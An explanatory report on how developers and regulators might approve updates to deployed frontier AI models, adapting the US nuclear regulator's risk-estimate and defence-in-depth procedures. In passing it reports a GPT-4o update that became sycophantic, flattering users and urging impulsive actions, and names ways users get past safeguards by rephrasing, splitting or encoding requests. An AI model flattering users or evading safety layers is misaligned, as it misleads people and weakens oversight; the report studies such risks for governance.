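# Approving Changes to Deployed Frontier AI Models with Risk Estimates and Checks on Layered Safeguards

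## What it means to approve a change to a deployed model

A deployed AI model is one that people already use. Developers keep changing such models by retraining them, connecting them to new tools, opening them to more users and adjusting the protections around them, often without changing the product's name. Approving a change means deciding, before it reaches users, whether the model will still be safe enough. A manager inside the company or a regulator may make the decision. Either way, they need to estimate how much risk the change adds and check that the protections against misuse still back one another up.

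### The model and what surrounds it

This report concerns frontier models, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced existing systems. Each has at its core a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, the strengths of its internal connections. Developers set these weights by training the network.

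Users always interact with a deployed model through a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes the model from the system built on it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other applications. Several parts of such a system matter for safety. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, let the model act as well as write. Classifiers are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model produces. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers to block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Account monitoring checks usage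 for signs of abuse, sometimes after the event, and leads to account closures where necessary. Access rules determine who may use the model and on what terms.

These protections, together with the model's training to refuse harmful requests, form layers of safeguards. Anthropic's published plan for one tier of its more dangerous models lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, threat intelligence and a rapid-response process.

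### Kinds of change

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, a study of what developers disclose after release, sort changes by where they occur. Some alter the weights. Others alter the system around them: prompts, classifiers, tools, or the rules that route a request to one model or another. A third group consists of differences between surfaces, as when a chatbot and the programming interface behave differently under the same model name. Current governance frameworks concentrate on the weights, they observe, although many changes happen elsewhere. In practice a reviewer will meet at least these six kinds:

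- New weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while ten documented releases passed behind it, as Abraham and Bucknall found.
- Further training of an existing model. In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the result was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.
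- New tools. A model with memory, a browser and a computer interface can work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Manus, an agent that searches the web, develops software and makes purchases.
- Longer autonomous runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.
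- Wider access. OpenAI first tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users and then extended it across ChatGPT in two days.
- Altered safeguards. The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%, by Anthropic's own figures. The company has since developed a successor. A change of this kind can lower risk as easily as raise it.

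Real updates mix these kinds of change, and the combination can behave differently from its parts. OpenAI had tested each improvement in its April 2025 update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A reviewer therefore has to test the finished version, even if each part has already been approved. OpenAI made two more changes to repair the problem. It rewrote the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release, and on Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

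### Risk before and after

In ordinary speech, "risk" can mean the chance of a bad event or its severity, but safety engineers combine the two. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. The NRC rates unicycling as low risk because riders fall often but rarely come to much harm. It rates skydiving as moderate risk because a skydiver whose parachute fails may well die, but precautions make that improbable.

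For frontier models the concern here is with severe events: occurrences of the large-scale harm that the review is meant to prevent, such as an attack with many deaths in which a model gave essential help. Once the reviewer has fixed how bad an event must be to count, the comparison between two versions can run on frequency alone. The base risk is the estimated yearly frequency of severe events before the change. The incremental risk is what the change adds:

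incremental risk = estimated risk after the change − base risk

The figure can be negative, since some changes make a system safer. It would be zero for a change that made severe events worse but not more frequent, so the reviewer still has to assess severity separately.

Where do such frequencies come from, if the events are rare or have never happened? The standard answer in nuclear engineering is probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the sequences of events leading to harm and estimates how often each occurs. Analysts begin with the outcome they want to prevent, which for a reactor is usually damage to the fuel in the core. They list the initiating events that could lead there, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how many times a year each happens. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains the next step, the event tree, a diagram that follows an initiating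 event through each protective system in turn and branches according to whether the system works. For each system a second diagram, the fault tree, traces how it could fail. The frequency of the outcome is then the sum over all the sequences that end in it:

F = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

Here f is the number of times per year that a sequence's initiating event is expected to occur, and p is the probability that all the failures needed to complete the sequence then follow.

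The arithmetic used for reactors also applies to AI models. The initiating event could be a person asking a model for help with a biological weapon. The sequence ends in harm if the model answers, the classifier fails to block the answer, account monitoring does not catch the user in time, and the help is good enough to turn an attempt that would have failed into a successful one. A more capable model raises the probability that the help is good enough, wider access raises f, and weaker refusals raise the probability that the model answers. Other kinds of change can be analyzed in the same way.

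Risk estimates are uncertain even for reactors because, according to the NRC, reality is more complex than any model, analysts have imperfect information, and chance plays a part. The NRC says this uncertainty can be handled by requiring enough safety margin and layers of protection to cover it, or by improving the estimate so that a smaller margin is enough. Frontier AI developers have far less to draw on to improve their estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that their safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit quantitative limits on risk. For now, approval decisions therefore have to rely heavily on layers of protection.

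### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is the engineering term for relying on several layers of safeguards, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. The NRC's *Defense in depth* calls for independent and redundant layers, so that a nuclear plant never relies on just one, however robust. A late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described AI developers as taking a similar approach, combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. Layering makes sense for these models because every known safeguard sometimes fails. For example, users can rephrase a request, split it into innocent-looking parts or, in some cases, disguise it in code.

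However, the number of layers can make a system look safer than it is. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident in January 1961, when a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process, and the accident defeated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, and only a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Engineers call the failure of several layers for one shared reason a common-cause failure. It is the main reason why multiplying the failure rates of separate layers can underestimate the risk.

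### The safety case

Numbers and layers still have to add up to a reason for approval. In many industries that reason takes the form of a safety case. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a UK defence standard: a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts:

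- the objectives, which state what "safe enough" means;
- the arguments that the system meets them;
- the evidence for those arguments;
- the scope within which the whole thing holds.

In their sketch for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. They then argue that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event.

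That sort of argument fails if an update gives the model the missing ability. More testing can't restore it, so the developer has to make a new argument, usually that the safeguards will hold. Buhl and colleagues allow for some change in their sketch, which includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, along with an allowance for further training. The sketch requires a new case once the buffer is used up.

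Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case can give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. AISI said in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, particularly for risks from loss of control.

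### Why a change differs from a first release

When a developer reviews a change to a deployed model, it can compare the new version with the one already in service, whereas a first release has no directly comparable predecessor. The reviewer can run the same tests on both versions and estimate the difference in risk, which is often easier than estimating the total risk of either. If a test exaggerates how much a model helps an attacker, it probably does so for both versions, and part of the error cancels. The total still matters, because the same small increase is harder to justify when the base risk is already high.

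Refusing an update also deprives users of less than refusing a first release does, because they still have the previous version. If an approved update goes wrong, the developer may be able to return to that version, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o.

Despite these advantages, the number of changes makes approval difficult. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many smaller adjustments. A full safety review for every adjustment would be slow and expensive, but a single approval at launch would soon be out of date. Regulators of medical software have faced the same difficulty. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on the governance of changing AI systems, describes them as moving from one-off approval towards control of changes throughout a product's life.

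Small increases also accumulate. Suppose each of five updates raises the frequency of severe events by 10%. After the fifth, the frequency is about 61% above where it started (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will see just the 10% increases, so someone has to track the total change from a fixed starting point.

An approval covers a particular version of a model, but outsiders may be unable to tell which version they are using. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that none let outsiders verify that they were being served the model described in the published evaluations. To check this, an external regulator would need access that the public does not have.

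### From version A to version B

These considerations can conflict. Suppose a developer wants to replace deployed version A with version B. B is more capable and comes with a better classifier, but it refuses harmful requests less reliably than A does.

Under B, more harmful requests will get past the model's refusals, and the answers would be more useful to an attacker who received them, but the new classifier will block more of those answers. The estimated risk might therefore rise, fall or barely change. Even if it barely changes, B relies more on the classifier and less on the model's refusals, so a weakness in the classifier would matter more than it did under A. Because the estimate of total risk can look acceptable even when defence in depth has weakened, a reviewer needs both the estimate and a check on the layers of protection.

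The most fully developed procedure for weighing the two comes from outside AI, in the US nuclear regulator's guide to approving changes at reactors. Applied to B, the questions come in roughly this order:

1. Is the change large enough to need a review?
2. What should the reviewer measure, given that waiting to count severe events is not an option?
3. How much added risk is tolerable, and how does that depend on the risk already there?
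4. How much does B add?
5. What evidence can stand in for the operating record that B does not yet have?
6. Has any one layer become too weak, whatever the total says?
7. Could a single cause defeat several layers at once?
8. Should the developer release B to everyone, restrict it or hold it back?
9. After release, what would show that the decision was wrong, and how fast could the developer withdraw B?

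## How the US nuclear regulator approves changes to reactors

A US nuclear plant has to stay within its licensing basis, which consists of the regulations, license conditions, safety analyses and commitments that the NRC relied on when it licensed the plant. An operator may want to change part of that basis, for instance to test a valve less often or to keep running for longer while a backup generator is under repair. Many such changes need a license amendment. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, third revision, 2018) explains how to support an application with risk estimates. Operators may use another method if it gives the NRC an adequate basis for its decision. They have to justify whichever method they choose, and the NRC staff then reach their own judgment.

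### Origins

Early reactor regulation was mostly deterministic. Designers had to show that a plant could withstand a fixed list of accidents with some margin, and regulators gave little weight to how likely each accident was. In August 1995 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely, as far as methods and data allowed, to complement the deterministic rules. They expected this to improve safety decisions, and they also wanted to use the agency's resources more efficiently and reduce unnecessary burdens on operators.

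The guide grew out of that policy, so one of its purposes has always been to let operators relax requirements. To discourage operators from using it only for that, the NRC also expects them to use the same analysis to find where requirements should be tighter, and to show that a change's benefits are in proportion to any risk it adds.

The standard of acceptable risk dates back to August 1986, when the commissioners issued safety goals under which the risk from nuclear plants should be no more than 0.1% of the other risks that the public faces. They applied this limit to both early deaths from an accident and later deaths from cancer. For example, if ordinary accidents killed 5 people in every 10,000 each year, a plant could add at most 5 in 10 million to a neighbor's yearly risk of early death.

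The NRC's guide permits only small increases in risk, and only where enough defence in depth and safety margin remain. The NRC could have allowed any change that still left the public adequately protected, but it chose the stricter rule because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

### Five principles and a four-part procedure

The NRC expects a proposed change to satisfy five principles:

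1. It meets the current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins, the gaps between what equipment should have to bear and what it can bear.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change afterwards.

Risk estimates are used mainly for the fourth principle. A change with a tiny estimated risk can still fail on defence in depth, which the NRC assesses through seven considerations. During the public consultation on the third revision, an industry body asked whether several small effects on those considerations could add up to a significant one. The NRC agreed that they could in its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*, and it reworded the guide.

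The procedure has four elements, which an operator may work through more than once. First, the operator defines the change by identifying which requirements, equipment and procedures it affects and why each requirement was originally imposed. Second, the operator does an engineering analysis covering defence in depth, safety margins and risk. Third, it plans how to introduce the change and monitor the results. The NRC expects the operator to introduce the change in phases if the analysis is uncertain and the change affects many parts of the plant. Finally, the operator submits the application, including the assumptions that could alter the decision and any unresolved findings from independent peer review.

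### What the NRC measures

The health risks in the safety goals are hard to calculate directly because an analyst would have to follow each accident from the first fault to the radiation doses people receive, which depend on factors like the weather and how quickly people can leave. The NRC accepts this kind of analysis in principle but warns that its methods, assumptions and uncertainties would need additional attention. In practice, operators use two surrogate measures that stop at an earlier point in the accident.

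Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents that damage the fuel in the core per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). It serves as a proxy for an individual's risk of dying from cancer some time after an accident.

Large early release frequency covers a narrower set of accidents, in which airborne radioactive material escapes rapidly from the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) before emergency measures such as evacuation can take effect. This frequency is a proxy for an individual's risk of early death.

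The NRC requires estimates of both the likelihood of core damage and the likelihood of a large release because a change can affect them differently. For example, weakening the containment might make a large release much more likely without changing the likelihood of core damage.

### The acceptance bands

The NRC sorts proposed changes into acceptance bands by how much risk they add. For increases above a certain size, it also considers the plant's total risk from all hazards. The figures below are per reactor-year.

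| Added core damage frequency | Added large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the application |
|---|---|---|
| Below zero | Below zero | The change satisfies the principle on risk |
| Under 1 in 1 million | Under 1 in 10 million | The NRC considers it without a calculated total |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | The NRC considers it only if total core damage frequency is under 1 in 10,000 and total large early release frequency is under 1 in 100,000, for whichever measure falls in this band |
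| Over 1 in 100,000 | Over 1 in 1 million | The NRC does not normally consider it |

The limits on large early releases are ten times stricter than those on core damage, and an application has to meet both. A fleet of 100 reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, would average one core damage accident a century. An increase of 1 in 1 million per year is 1% of that frequency.

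The NRC will consider an application that falls within a permissible band, but approval still depends on the other four principles. The exemption from calculating a total is also conditional. If there are signs, such as a troubled operating history, that a plant's core damage frequency is well above 1 in 10,000, the NRC wants the operator to focus on lowering it, and the operator may have to explain why it should not do so.

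The NRC deliberately treats the boundaries between bands as approximate, and it reviews an application more closely as the results approach a boundary. An operator whose estimate is slightly too high may still argue for more lenient treatment, for instance because the analysis overstated some risks or left out some benefits. The operator must then also check that the analysis has not left out any harms, such as extra work for the control-room staff.

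That flexibility depends on having an outside reviewer. When operators approve their own changes, the NRC tells them to treat the guidelines as firm limits, which are unmet if the estimate exceeds them. Operators can then bring the case to the NRC with more information, and the NRC can use its discretion.

### One change worked through

Suppose an operator wants more time to repair its two emergency diesel generators while the reactor keeps running. The generators power the cooling pumps if the plant loses its outside electricity supply. All the figures in this example are invented:

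- The plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year.
- Under the new rule, one generator or the other is out of service for an extra 2% of the year.
- The remaining generator fails when needed with a probability of 0.05.
- If both are unavailable, the staff fail to restore power or cool the core in some other way with a probability of 0.1.

The added core damage frequency is roughly the product of the four:

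0.03 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000003

That is 3 in 1 million per reactor-year, which puts the change in the middle band. The operator must therefore show that the plant's total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000, or 100 in 1 million. A plant with a total of 40 in 1 million can proceed with this change, but one with a total of 120 in 1 million can't.

The operator must also check large early releases. If one in 20 of the added core damage accidents led to such a release, the added frequency would be 1.5 in 10 million. This also falls in the middle band, so the plant's total frequency of large early releases must be below 1 in 100,000.

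The operator could offer to keep a portable generator on site. If this reduced the last probability in the list from 0.1 to 0.03, the added core damage frequency would fall to 0.9 in 1 million and the added release frequency to 0.45 in 10 million. Both would be in the lowest permissible band. However, the core damage figure would be so close to the boundary of 1 in 1 million that the NRC would expect a more detailed analysis. The NRC would also ask whether the plant would rely too much on staff connecting the generator in time.

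### Three kinds of uncertainty

The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in these estimates. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's inputs, such as how often a generator fails to start. Analysts assign probabilities to the possible values of each input, and a computer uses them to calculate the probabilities of the possible results. The NRC then compares the mean of those results, their probability-weighted average, with the bands.

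Using the mean gives weight to unlikely but bad possibilities. Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that a change adds 0.5 in 1 million to core damage frequency and a 10% chance that it adds 20 in 1 million. The most likely value is in the lowest permissible band, but the mean is 2.45 in 1 million, which is in the middle band.

Multiplying mean failure probabilities underestimates risk when several components share the same uncertain probability. For example, two identical generators might have the same failure probability, which is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09. The mean is 0.05, and multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 gives a 0.25% chance that both fail. But if one generator is the unreliable kind, so is the other, so the correct average is (0.01² + 0.09²) ÷ 2, or 0.41%. The NRC therefore expects analysts to link such probabilities in the calculation, unless they can show that doing so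 makes no difference to the decision. The 0.41% figure still assumes that the generators fail independently once their true failure probability is known, and common-cause failures would raise it further.

Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to model things like human performance or common-cause failures. Analysts usually pick one model and test whether a reasonable alternative would change the conclusion. The NRC counts an alternative as reasonable if it has broad technical acceptance and at least as sound a basis as the original. In the generator example, an equally credible model of how long power cuts last might raise the probability of failing to restore cooling from 0.1 to 0.4. The added core damage frequency would then be 12 in 1 million, and the NRC wouldn't normally consider a change that adds that much. The operator would have to explain why the alternative model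 did not suit its plant, or change the proposal.

Completeness uncertainty comes from what the analysis leaves out. Sometimes methods exist but analysts haven't fully applied them, as with some external hazards or with a reactor that is shut down. In other cases no method exists. The NRC's example is that analysts can't yet explicitly calculate how an organization's performance affects risk. The size of an omitted risk is inherently hard or impossible to determine.

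When a risk model is incomplete, the NRC suggests widening the analysis, applying stricter limits, or arguing that the missing part doesn't matter to the decision. The operator can also redesign the change to avoid the gap. If the model does not cover a reactor that is shut down, for example, the operator can propose a change that applies only while the reactor is running. This works best for very small increases in risk, where the NRC does not require a calculation of total risk, because a missing part of the model can distort that total even if the change does not affect it.

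### Several changes at once

Operators can ask for several changes together, and the NRC will assess each change individually as well as their net effect. If any of the changes raises risk, the operator has to estimate the contribution of each one and address its uncertainty. The NRC prefers the changes to be related but doesn't require it.

Even if a package of changes has a favorable effect on total risk, it should not raise the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, turn minor ones into significant ones, or create significant new ones. An operator also may not use a decrease in unlikely accidents to offset an increase in fairly likely ones. The NRC's example is a package that makes steam generator tubes rupture more often but improves the plant's resistance to earthquakes.

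Suppose the first change adds 5 in 1 million to core damage frequency and the second subtracts 5 in 1 million by reducing the risk from earthquakes. The two estimates cancel out, but the reduction is less certain than the increase because it depends on which theory of the local seismic hazard is right, and experts may disagree. If the operator later alters one part of an approved package, it has to check whether the rest is still acceptable.

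The NRC also asks operators to track changes over time. An application should list each earlier change that the risk model does not yet include, with its estimated effect, so that small increases in risk do not accumulate unnoticed.

### The record of real accidents

Critics of reactor risk assessment argue that serious accidents have happened more often than the models suggest. The best-known cases are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. These accidents severely damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is two and a half times the NRC's guideline of one per 10,000, and assessments of individual plants often give figures well below the guideline. Including smaller partial meltdowns would raise the rate further.

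Defenders reply that a worldwide average is weak evidence about a particular plant. Chernobyl's design was very different from that of US reactors, and the industry changed equipment and training after each accident. The number of accidents is also small. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, one would expect two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. The actual total is three if Fukushima counts as one accident, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, or five if each meltdown counts separately. At that rate, chance alone would produce three or more accidents about a third of the time, but five or more only about 5% of the time.

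So the record does not prove that the models are badly wrong. But the reply about Fukushima is also a concession, because one event disabled protections at several reactors at once, and a model that examines each reactor separately can miss that kind of accident. The critics' case is therefore strongest against relying on the estimates alone, which the NRC does not do. It describes defence in depth as a way to account for unknown and unforeseen failures that appear in neither the risk assessment nor the traditional engineering analysis.

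### The 2026 rule changes

The NRC is now rewriting many of its regulations. President Trump ordered the revision in May 2025 and gave the agency 18 months to finish, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The most relevant proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* of July 2026, keeps Regulatory Guide 1.174 and relies on it for the two risk measures and the treatment of defence in depth. The proposal would let operators use those measures to show that some changes need no prior approval.

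In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal overall but saw a weakness in giving operators detailed numerical limits and little guidance on how to judge whether defence in depth and safety margins remain adequate. NRC staff now check those judgments when they review applications under the guide. For changes that operators approved themselves, the check would come later, so the committee recommended that early audits and inspections focus on those judgments.

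FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported that in October 2026 the NRC called another rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order. So the July proposal was presumably still pending then.

The guide applies to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, and its surrogate measures suit that technology. New reactor designs may instead use Part 53, a voluntary licensing route that the NRC affirmed in March 2026, under which applicants propose their own overall risk measures and targets. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment is central to this route but largely complementary under the older rules.

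### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could adopt much of this procedure. It could estimate the incremental risk of an update, set a stricter limit when the base risk is high, and require the layers of safeguards to pass a separate check regardless of the estimate. It could also require the team that wants the update to justify it. Under the rules on packages, the developer would have to estimate separately the effects of version B's greater capability, weaker refusals and better classifier, and it could not use a reduction in a rare form of misuse to justify an increase in a common one. If it had no good way to assess what B might do with a web browser, it could release B without the browser.

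The reactor model has nothing comparable to an adversary who adapts. The typical hazards that the NRC lists for a risk assessment are internal failures, fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds, whereas people who misuse AI models actively look for weaknesses. A classifier might miss one harmful request in 100 during testing, but once someone finds a wording that gets past it and shares the method, the miss rate for everyone who copies it could be close to 100%. The risk can rise sharply even if the developer changes nothing. An estimate made before release therefore goes out of date sooner than one for a pump or a valve, and an average over past attempts may be a poor guide to the next one.

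AI also has no accepted model of base risk, and nothing comparable to the common technical standard, peer review and decades of operating data behind reactor estimates. This matters most in the middle band, where the NRC considers a change only if the operator can reasonably show that total risk is low enough. An AI developer that applied this rule honestly would often have to reject updates in this band because it couldn't show that. It could still consider updates that clearly reduced risk or added very little, but it would need evidence even to claim that an update adds very little. Borrowing the NRC's numbers would not solve the problem, because they derive from safety goals for reactors and from the relationship between core damage, radioactive releases and deaths.

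Nuclear approvals also move more slowly. *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026) describes hearing rules under which a contested license amendment will generally follow a 12-month schedule. OpenAI made its five major updates to GPT-4o in about that time. A developer that used the NRC's method would need to prepare much of the analysis in advance, keep it up to date and reserve the full review for changes that could alter the result. The pressure to move quickly would also tempt developers to approve their own changes, and in such cases the NRC applies its boundaries strictly instead of treating them as blurred.

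Finally, the capability that an AI update is meant to add is often the one that creates the risk. A nuclear operator that wants more time to repair a generator is trying to lower costs or gain flexibility, and it can often make up for the lost protection in another way. Some nuclear changes are closer to the AI case. Running a reactor at higher power, for example, produces more electricity but also more heat to remove after a shutdown. Benefit and risk are harder to separate in AI, because the skill that lets a model help a biologist plan a legitimate experiment may also help someone plan an attack. The NRC asks operators close to its limits whether they could make the change with less added risk. An AI developer might reduce the added risk by giving the new capability to fewer people or putting stronger safeguards around it, since removing the capability would defeat the purpose of the update.

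## Deciding which changes need a review

A developer can't fully review every update, so it needs a quick way to pick out the changes that should get a full review. Engineers call this first step screening. After screening, the developer either makes the change on its own authority and records it, runs a short check first, or sends the change to a full review with a risk estimate and tests of every layer of safeguards.

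A screen that is too loose lets dangerous changes reach users unreviewed, while one that is too strict fills reviewers' time with harmless changes and delays urgent repairs to safeguards. Regulators of reactors and of medical devices have each worked out a compromise.

### Changes that reactor operators can make themselves

The reactor rule is 10 CFR 50.59 (section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). Most of its current wording dates from the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would cope with accidents. The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets operators depart from what that report describes without asking the NRC, within certain bounds.

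An NRC document on the rule divides the work into an applicability determination, a screening and an evaluation. The operator first checks whether a more specific regulation governs the proposal. It then asks whether the proposal is a "change" at all, meaning that it affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. Repainting a corridor would normally not count. If the proposal is a change, the operator evaluates it and must obtain a license amendment first if it would do any of the following:

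- make an accident that the report already covers more than minimally more frequent;
- make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely;
- make the consequences of such an accident or malfunction more than minimally worse (two separate criteria in the rule);
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result (again two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold back radioactive material;
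- depart from the method of evaluation on which the safety analysis rests.

One such effect is enough to require a review, even if the change also brings improvements elsewhere. This is sensible for a screen, because weighing gains against losses takes the kind of analysis that screening is meant to reserve for fewer changes.

Any AI equivalent should include the criterion on methods, because a developer could weaken the case for a model's safety by switching to an easier test without changing the model. Reactor operators may change an evaluation method on their own only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that use.

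An operator that makes a change without an amendment must record why it didn't need one. It must also send the NRC a brief description of its changes, with a summary of each evaluation, at least every 24 months. The NRC can therefore check the operator's judgment, but only after the change has been made.

Part 53, the newer licensing route, has a similar procedure but adds a condition. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a change that an operator makes without NRC approval must not cause "more than a minimal decrease in defense in depth." eCFR's *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval* also covers changes to programs and organizations, as well as equipment. A screen modeled on Part 53 could therefore catch an AI developer weakening a safeguard without changing any software, for example by halving the team that reads its account-monitoring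 alerts.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale, faces a problem closer to that of AI developers, because manufacturers want to keep improving the machine-learning software in some devices. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes a way for manufacturers to do this without submitting a new application each time.

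The manufacturer submits a plan along with the device. The plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which reported on the guidance's first final version in December 2024. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing submission, according to Mondaq's summary of the August 2025 version. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

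Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. It might plan to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals and commit to releasing each new version only if it misses no more strokes than the original on a test set not used in training. The regulator reviews the plan once, and the company can then use it for many updates. A plan to "improve the software" would not work, because nobody could say in advance which tests would be sufficient.

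Some AI updates fit this approach well. For example, a developer that wants to retrain a classifier every week on newly discovered jailbreaks could get approval for the whole series by specifying the data sources, the tests and the highest acceptable miss rate in advance. The miss rate is the share of harmful attempts reaching a layer that get past it. The tests would need regular additions to keep up with new attacks. New weights for the main model fit much less well, because further training of a general-purpose model can produce abilities the developer didn't intend, and a plan can only set limits on effects that someone thought to measure.

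### What triggers a review of an AI model today

The most detailed rules for AI are in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 and has since confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The code's safety chapter sets out duties for developers of models with "systemic risk," roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The drafters assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

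The Code has two levels of review. Developers run light, often automated, tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training, a wider group of users or a new tool. They must do a full assessment before a model first goes on the market, and again whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Developers set the criteria for what is acceptable. The full assessment can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

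Samwald and colleagues give examples of such grounds. The model's capabilities, tendencies or what it can act on may have changed materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power per answer. People may be using it differently, or other companies may have built it into new products. There may have been a serious incident or a near miss, or a better testing method may have shown that the old results were wrong. If the developer makes a deliberate change that triggers this rule, it must finish the assessment and update its report on the model before releasing the change. For other causes, it has a "reasonable amount of time." Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

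One exception is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The developer compares its model with a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The comparison has three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different route to harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
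3. The developer knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

If a model meets these conditions for every systemic risk, its developer doesn't have to do the six-monthly update or bring in outside evaluators. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, called this "a pretty broad ranging clause" that helps keep the Code focused on the frontier. One weak point is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had the full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

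California's SB 53 has a much vaguer trigger. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but developers with revenue above $500 million a year must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to explain how they decide. Anthropic similarly proposed that developers update their system cards, the public documents describing a model's tests, "if models are substantially modified."

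SB 53 lets large developers write their own definition, but it limits that freedom by requiring them to comply with the frameworks they publish. This requirement has already led to a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model the company rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

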